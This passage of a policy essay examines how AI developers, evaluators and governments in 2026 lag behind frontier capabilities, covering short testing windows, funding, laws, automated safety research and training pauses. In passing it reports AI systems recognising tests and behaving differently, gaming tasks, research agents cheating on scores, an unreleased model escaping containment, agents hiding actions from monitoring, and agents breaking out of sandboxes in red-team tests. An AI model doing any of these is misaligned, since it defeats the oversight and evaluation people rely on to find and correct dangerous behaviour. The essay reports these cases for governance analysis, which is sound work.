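| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

GPT-5 came closest to the standard. METR received the first version of the model 20 business days before its release, though METR's evaluation took only three weeks. Some older models had longer tests. For example, OpenAI's outside testers began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in 2024.

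The list cannot establish a trend by itself, because it covers only tests with published lengths, and its compiler used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. But evaluators' own accounts suggest the same trend. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days instead of weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, said outside testers often have only 10 to 14 days' notice.

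A short test can miss a rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one out of ten long runs, and usage limits allow an evaluator one long run a day, four days of testing would miss the behaviour about 66% of the time, and 20 days about 12%. Such limits are common because testers often share one usage-limited connection to the model.

Some evaluators respond by testing less. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give any formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

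Evaluators have gained better access for investigations that are not tied to a launch. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives that report's main conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without any human knowing. An investigation like this can change a company's procedures, but it can't replace testing a model that is about to be released.

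### Why funding does not quickly produce valid tests

Evaluators can buy some of what they lack, but it is expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1–2 million. The test would also become less useful over time, because once a software maker fixes a flaw and publishes the details, later models may learn the answer in training.

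Other kinds of test also stop being useful. Krishnan complains that models exhaust old benchmarks within months and that test questions leak into training data. Suppose a set of tests takes seven months to build, as in the developer's plan, and stays useful for six. An evaluator that starts a new set only when the old one stops being useful would have a useful test 46% of the time. With two teams working in alternation, that could rise to about 92%. Extra money would help a great deal in this case, provided the evaluator could find a second team.

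Funding has not yet solved the problem of models that recognise a test and behave differently. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Even when a model does not change its behaviour for a test, the result may not hold elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system with tools and then to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents.

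Evaluation can still provide valuable evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. But he thinks it is very difficult to show that test results apply outside the specific settings tested. A release decision usually requires knowing whether they do, because customers will use the model in settings that nobody tested.

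Evaluators also have to secure their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A developer that shares an unreleased model has to trust the evaluator's security, so a new evaluator may need months of security work before developers give it such models to test.

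### Who pays, and who can refuse

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free computing and access to unreleased models, which it admits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that evaluators can avoid such ties entirely, because people with the right expertise will usually have met.

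Anthropic, by contrast, is directly funding the Accenture evaluators it is embedding in the company, as it pledged to do in September. Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other firms. Anthropic said funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

Direct payment alone does not disqualify an evaluator, since public companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. But the law requires larger companies to have their controls audited, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. An AI developer can stop using an evaluator it dislikes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Donations free evaluators from relying on developers' money, but METR still cannot use its $71 million to test a model that a company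 refuses to share.

Evaluators' access can also depend on what employees feel free to say, as a dispute at OpenAI in October shows. OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two men, they will probably tell evaluators less, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

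Companies can also ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports and judged that 179 of the findings pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the study tracked for policy uptake, and only one case involved binding action.

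The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Some evaluations have also clearly led to a response. For example, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's rate of compliance with manipulation requests by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, which was raising money for FAR.AI's work. But when a company doesn't respond publicly, regulators and customers cannot tell whether it fixed the fault.

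### The British and American testing bodies

The UK took about two years to go from founding an institute to testing new models regularly. The government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute published its first test results in May 2024. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Between September 2025 and February 2026 the UK institute tested three Anthropic models before release.

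The institute's two years are about as long as a typical software firm took to climb one maturity level, even though the institute started with political support, public money and few old procedures to replace. Regular testing may have begun earlier than the published record suggests. Even once the institute could test one model after another, it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

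The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. In February 2025 it authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. Scale argued that governments would struggle to build enough testing capacity themselves. That may well be true, but Scale had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

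This capacity would limit any law that made review compulsory. CAISI had one week to review each of the last two Claude Opus models in the table. If the law gave it 20 business days per model and each team worked on one model at a time, the same staff could review only a quarter as many models.

If six developers each released four major models a year, the 24 reviews would take 96 weeks of work at four weeks each. That is too much for one team and would nearly fill the year for two. Launches also tend to come close together, because companies respond to each other. If three developers submitted models in the same week and there were two teams, one developer would wait four weeks for its review to start. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that the danger now begins during training and internal testing, well before launch. If the government also reviewed each model before internal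 use, the work would double.

If Congress required reviews without providing enough reviewers, the queue would either delay launches or push reviewers to approve models after a superficial check. Hiring would also be slow, since METR struggles to fill posts even with salaries that few government pay scales can compete with.

### Laws and standards that start late

Several laws that would give outside bodies more authority have yet to take full effect.

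| Law | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 |
| Illinois | Audits | 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval | August 2028 |

The two European dates result from a postponement. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies would need were late and that some countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. For the listed uses, the preparation period grew from 24 months to 40, an overrun of two-thirds,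 which is about the same proportion as in the defence software contracts that Humphrey described.

The delay gives banks and hospitals longer to prepare, but it also removes a deadline that might have made them start. The delay does not apply to the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office enforces. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thinks the office lacks the capacity to enforce them and that private nonprofits have stepped in to help. The same few organisations often support several public bodies. METR, for example, partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the AI Office, so adding up the capacity of regulators and evaluators would count some people twice.

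California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check their claims. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treated basic matters as decisions for the state to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report concluded that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, before its results are known.

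People who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. This fits Bloomfield's point that careers often cross in such a small field.

Illinois's audits will begin at least 13 months after December 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would by then be able to complete tasks at least 12 times as long as they can today. Auditors who start training now would have to learn on much weaker models than the ones they will examine.

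Some lawmakers want governments to license private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would do this nationally. In September, California's governor signed two related bills, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors. Freedman, whose organisation helped draft the federal bill, argues that without licensing, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may start approving whatever they see. Licensing would make it easier for a small developer to find a reviewer it can trust, but it wouldn't train new ones by itself.

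According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies were working in September on their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Common standards would let a newcomer build its tests to one specification instead of comparing twelve frameworks. The nuclear industry founded INPO just as quickly, but INPO had the backing of a government regulator that could close plants. The AI companies' body would have no such backing, and the work of agreeing on standards would only begin once it launched.

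### Organisations that use AI

Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it, as Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios. These companies can rarely test a frontier-level model themselves, so they depend on what developers and evaluators publish, and on their own rules for which data a model can access, who checks its work and who can switch it off.

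In the survey that McClure and Gerdau cite, companies' governance readiness fell by two points in a year, which suggests little progress on such rules. Developers' models improved greatly over a comparable period, so the readiness gap would have widened even if the figure had not changed.

Self-ratings are a poor guide to a company's readiness, and they can fall even as its governance improves. Suppose a bank gives itself three out of five because it has a written AI policy. During the year it starts to monitor its AI agents and discovers dozens that nobody approved. Its governance has improved, but a sensible manager might now give it two. Experienced companies report more compliance problems than newcomers, which is consistent with this.

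Other companies will rate themselves too highly, because the person who answers the survey may be responsible for the work or may not know what other departments do. Even public companies often failed to report weak accounting controls when the law required them to, and an anonymous survey about AI carries no penalty for a wrong answer. Its respondents may also change from year to year, so a two-point fall could come from a different mix of companies.

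Average ratings are more useful for comparing one part of governance with another than for measuring how fast companies improve. A bank would learn more about its readiness from questions with checkable answers, such as how long it takes to disconnect a model from customer data and when staff last tried to do it.

### How ready countries are

National assessments have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, including law, institutions, testing, incident reporting and international cooperation. It used public information up to 31 August 2026, left out military AI and did not rank the countries.

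Most of the 24 countries were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation. They were weaker in technical testing, checking whether companies comply, and holding them to account. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy risky systems, or for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. A government may therefore have an AI office but no settled procedure for handling a developer's report of a break-in.

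Countries, like AI developers, seem to have begun with the parts of AI governance that are easiest to announce. The method may exaggerate this pattern, because outsiders can find a new institute in public records much more easily than a competent testing team. It may also miss work that governments keep secret, such as tests by intelligence agencies. The contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from China, whose government was among those with an interest in how the results looked.

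The assessment covers a single date, so it doesn't measure the rate of improvement. It is the first in a planned annual series, and a second edition with the same countries and indicators could show whether governments are building testing and incident response as quickly as they founded institutes.

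## Ways to close the gap

Governments, evaluators and developers can all narrow the readiness gap by starting before they need to, borrowing what others have built, using AI for the safety work, or delaying the models. In the readiness calculation, an early start reduces S, borrowing and AI reduce B, and a delay increases A. For a small developer, borrowing probably saves the most time. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, while most of what organisations have to build takes months or years.

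### Starting before the need

METR's template for developers behind the frontier shows what an early start involves. The developer makes easy commitments that apply immediately and more demanding ones that take effect later. From the first day, it runs public benchmarks on its best models during development and before each release. It publishes the scores, makes a named person or team responsible for the tests, and consults an outside auditor every three to six months.

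The cheap promises are enough as long as three conditions hold:

- the models score below the best models of early 2024 on general benchmarks;
- they score well below those models and human experts on tests of biology, hacking and AI research;
- the developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the exact scores blank but gives reference points. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57%.

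As soon as any condition fails, the more demanding promises take effect. The developer must test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and get an outside organisation's approval before it trains a larger model. A model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon needs protection against most criminal groups and dishonest staff, roughly RAND's security level 3. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the full tests that its security is good enough, it must halt frontier development until it can.

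Four weeks is enough time to check security but not to build it. In the plan for the developer with nine months, level 3 takes 18 months, so a company that started only when the trigger went off would have to stop training for about 17 months. To avoid this, the trigger has to come long before models become dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the time horizon of the developer's models doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon doubles five times in 18 months, so the developer has to start on security when its models can complete tasks that take a person only an hour and a quarter. For the full 26-month plan, it has to start when they can complete tasks of about 16 minutes.

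METR's example thresholds would no longer give that much warning. A company that builds on a good open-weight model in late 2026 passes the early-2024 capability level on its first day, so all the expensive commitments apply at once. The company could set the thresholds higher, but it would then reach them closer to the point of danger.

The template's forecasts are more useful for planning. The developer measures how its scores rise with computing power and estimates how much it would need to reach each threshold. It can then use its purchasing plans to turn each estimate into a date, and count back to its latest safe start date. The forecasts can miss improvements made after training, so the template calls for repeating the full tests at least every six months once the expensive promises apply.

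There is some evidence that early habits save time later. The software checkers were able to reach maturity level 2 in six months because they had already worked in an orderly way for almost two years.

The main objection is that early procedures cost money and may fit the wrong risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that frameworks have to prepare for risks that have not yet emerged. METR's template is an example of the second problem. For hacking, it includes steps for the developer to study how a model might affect the world's cybersecurity and to consider releasing it only to verified users. It has no step for containing the model during tests, which is where the incidents of 2026 began.

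Much of the early work is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. Responding to any serious incident requires records of what the models did, someone with the authority to shut them down, and a list of people to call. A developer can build these first and wait to start on safeguards against particular dangers until its forecasts justify them. Security is the exception, because a company that starts on level 3 security too early may spend a lot to protect a model that isn't dangerous, although it also protects its trade secrets.

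### Borrowing what others have built

A small developer can adapt published procedures instead of inventing its own. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, is in the public domain, so any company may copy it. METR warns that its drafts are illustrative and not recommendations. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could help a new developer recognise which jailbreaks need a response the same night, even if it has not dealt with hundreds of them.

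Every part of a governance system has something a developer can borrow and something it has to do itself.

| Part | What a developer can borrow | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | METR's drafts, the leaders' frameworks | Decide which promises it will keep when they become costly |
| Safety team | Contractors and outside specialists | Employ people who can understand and question their results |
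| Capability tests | Public benchmarks, outside evaluators | Give the testers the model early enough |
| Security | Space in a well-protected data centre | Limit and monitor its own staff's access |
| Release decisions | Advice, or a formal outside approval | Obey a refusal |
| Incident response | Specialists on call | Keep records and be able to cut off access |
| Outside review | The reviewers | Have decisions for them to examine |

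Borrowing tests and evaluators could shorten the 26-month plan considerably. In that plan, the developer spends six months hiring a team and seven building tests before its first proper release decision. If an outside evaluator could run shared tests from month 3 instead, the developer would make its three release decisions in months 3, 7 and 11, and the first outside review would end in month 16, ten months earlier. Security would then take the longest, at 18 months, unless the developer rented most of its security too. The developer would still not finish everything in nine months, but it would have test results and some practice at making release decisions when its new model was ready.

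The authority to refuse a release is the hardest part of governance to get from outside the company. A company can give away some of it. Under METR's template, an outside organisation shares the final decision on which dangerous abilities the developer can rule out, and it must approve each larger training run. But the company makes this promise in its own policy, which its committee can change with two weeks' notice. An outside veto therefore holds only if the managers would have accepted an internal one, or if a law stops them from withdrawing it.

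Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She said they also need common standards of measurement, a way to report failures to other people affected, and rules that force the company to fix what they find.

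A review at OpenAI shows that outsiders can supply a skill that even a leading developer lacks, but the developer still decides what to do about the results. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

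Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, should be able to check such fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes what the companies have done so far but says the evaluators are not getting the full access promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

Borrowing also makes many companies depend on the same few evaluators, who are already short of staff and time. If a shared test misses a danger, every developer that relies on it will miss it too. Elon Musk proposes that companies test each other's models before release, which would add many skilled testers. But it would also give each company an early look at its rivals' models, so the companies with the most to hide may refuse. A small developer can protect itself more cheaply by keeping a few tests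 of its own for the uses it knows best.

### Using AI for the safety work

A newer idea is to have AI do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The automated researchers were agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

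For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model to behave better, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. A second AI system read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used each other's scores to choose what to try next.

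The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience, to propose their own methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

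The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reason. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The headline figures for deception make the difference look especially large, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and six humans closing 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

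In a more realistic test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and the score covered only the ten failures. If a small company could do the same, it could correct known faults in a few days instead of waiting to hire specialists. Anthropic has published the software so that others can try.

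The paper's title reflects the method's limits and claims less than the title of an earlier version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents need a score to improve, so they can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Researchers in another Anthropic study concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing good tests. Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days also take days to measure, so a research agent can't try 150 fixes for them in a weekend.

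*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a more serious objection, which is that when people can't easily judge the work, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree may be little better evidence than one. A developer who combines them could reach a confident but wrong safety assessment.

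Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating, and the monitor was another copy of the same model.

Faster research also leaves people with more to check. If reading the paper for each method took half an hour, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read all 1,601. The study also used AI for the checking, so somebody has to decide how far to trust that AI.

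AI therefore speeds up some parts of governance much more than others. If it reduced the time to build capability tests from seven months to one, the 26-month plan would still take 20 months, because the developer would have to hire its team, make three real decisions and go through a review. An AI system can prepare the evidence for a refusal in an afternoon, but it can't show that managers will respect the refusal when a launch is at stake.

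AI that speeds up governance work also brings dangerous models closer. Suppose a developer has 12 months until its model arrives and needs 12 months to build governance, with six for research and six for decisions and review. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the model arrives in six months, but governance takes nine because decisions and review still take six. The developer is now three months late instead of just in time. AI helps to close the gap only if developers use more of it for safety than for making stronger models, or if people also find ways to make sound decisions faster.

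Security testing is a good place to start because an attack either works or it doesn't. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI found and fixed these weaknesses in less than two weeks, while training was paused.

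### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped from its closed environment. Nolan (2026) describes a similar step at Anthropic, disclosed about two weeks later. Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

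| Company | What it stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | About two weeks, announced 18 August; its largest planned run waited longer | New safeguards, for the largest run | Moved resources to safety |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice tasks and outside hacking tests for unreleased models | Several weeks after incidents disclosed in July | Manual review or better monitoring for the riskiest tasks | Moved about 150 product engineers |
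| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests and repairs | Attacked its own systems with agents, fixed flaws, blocked internet access, improved monitoring and shutdown |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Its own satisfaction with security and safety progress | Moved more staff, fixed over 18,000 security issues |

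The staff transfer at Anthropic is the best evidence that a pause can be productive. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally train new models worked on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

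Those criteria matter because a team that can't go back until the work is done has a reason to finish it, while a pause with a fixed end date rewards waiting. Anthropic was less strict about the practice tasks. By early September it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, although OODA Loop reports that some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

The effect of the later delay is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives a figure of 18,000 issues, but judging the delay would also require knowing how serious they were and how many remain. Borrowed engineers can fix a list of faults quickly, but if they all return to their products, nobody is left to maintain the new procedures. OpenAI had a related problem in August, when it gained time but had recently lost people who knew how to use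 it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that several senior safety staff, including the company's head of safety systems, had left.

Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because it mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

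All four pauses were short compared with the work that remains. Eleven days was enough to find and repair flaws in OpenAI's existing systems. A company that still has to hire its first safety team would only just have advertised the jobs in that time.

### The case for an extra year or two

Amodei wants much more time than his company has taken so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and if they used that time well. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,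 he would use the time to make models follow human values, understand what happens inside them, test them more thoroughly, and run the companies more carefully.

Employees of competing AI companies had already signed a letter supporting the idea, *Pacing the Frontier*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants companies to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. She explained in August that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. The readiness calculation uses the same test, since the length of the delay depends on how much is left to build.

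By that test, Anthropic has offered little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining a year would take four to six generations of models under the proposed law and 26 under Anthropic's own rule.

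Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how inadequate the 14-day wait is. Even if six more generations remain once AI can fully build its own successors, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the rule a small first step and an experiment, which is fair, since a company that has never enforced such a wait will learn something from trying one.

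Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that even a year or two of slowdown would be too little, and that making the risk very small requires many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and to resume research slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

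The main disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to make far more capable AI safe, and nobody has good evidence on that. There is more evidence about the ordinary parts of governance. Software organisations needed about a year or two to move up one maturity level, so that much extra time would greatly help companies that started building governance on the first day, but would barely help those that didn't.

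### When rivals do not stop

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

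Zuckerberg's position has some merit, because a company can hold back an unready model without its rivals' permission. But each company that does so bears the disadvantage of waiting alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was delaying its next one.

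A company that postpones its own model always gets more time to prepare for it, but everyone else gains time only until another company releases a similar model. If the leader is three months ahead and waits six weeks, everyone gains six weeks. If it waits a year, the rest of the world still gains only three months, because a competitor will have released a similar model by then.

Amodei's estimates of how far ahead companies are limit how much time his plan can gain. The top American companies are only a few months apart, so one of them acting alone could gain a few months at most. All of them together might gain six to 12 months, which is how far behind he estimates Chinese developers usually are. Even 12 months is only the low end of his "year or two". He hopes to lengthen the lead with stricter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, but without these measures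 a longer slowdown needs China's participation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai reaches the same conclusion, though it also describes Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to strengthen the company's market position.

Coordination has begun slowly even among the American companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but that agreement might be difficult. On 30 November OpenAI instead proposed common standards under which each company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed an agreed level of ability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes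 such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

The proposal would deal with that problem if companies could agree on how to measure models' ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures either, and the company did not specify who would enforce the limits.

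Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for government enforcement depends entirely on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that rules written around the largest developers may protect them from competition. A law could reduce the risk to competition by applying only to companies whose models are near the frontier. Making the regulator trustworthy is harder, because the public bodies that would enforce a speed limit are still building the skills they need.

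The developer with nine months left can delay its release without waiting for any of this. Stronger models than its own already exist, so releasing later would not make the world less safe, whatever its rivals do. Under the original plan, a four-month delay would let it finish its capability tests before deciding on the release, and a nine-month delay would let it finish security level 3 as well. It would lose customers in the meantime, and the delay would gain it nothing if it ran out of money before finishing the work.
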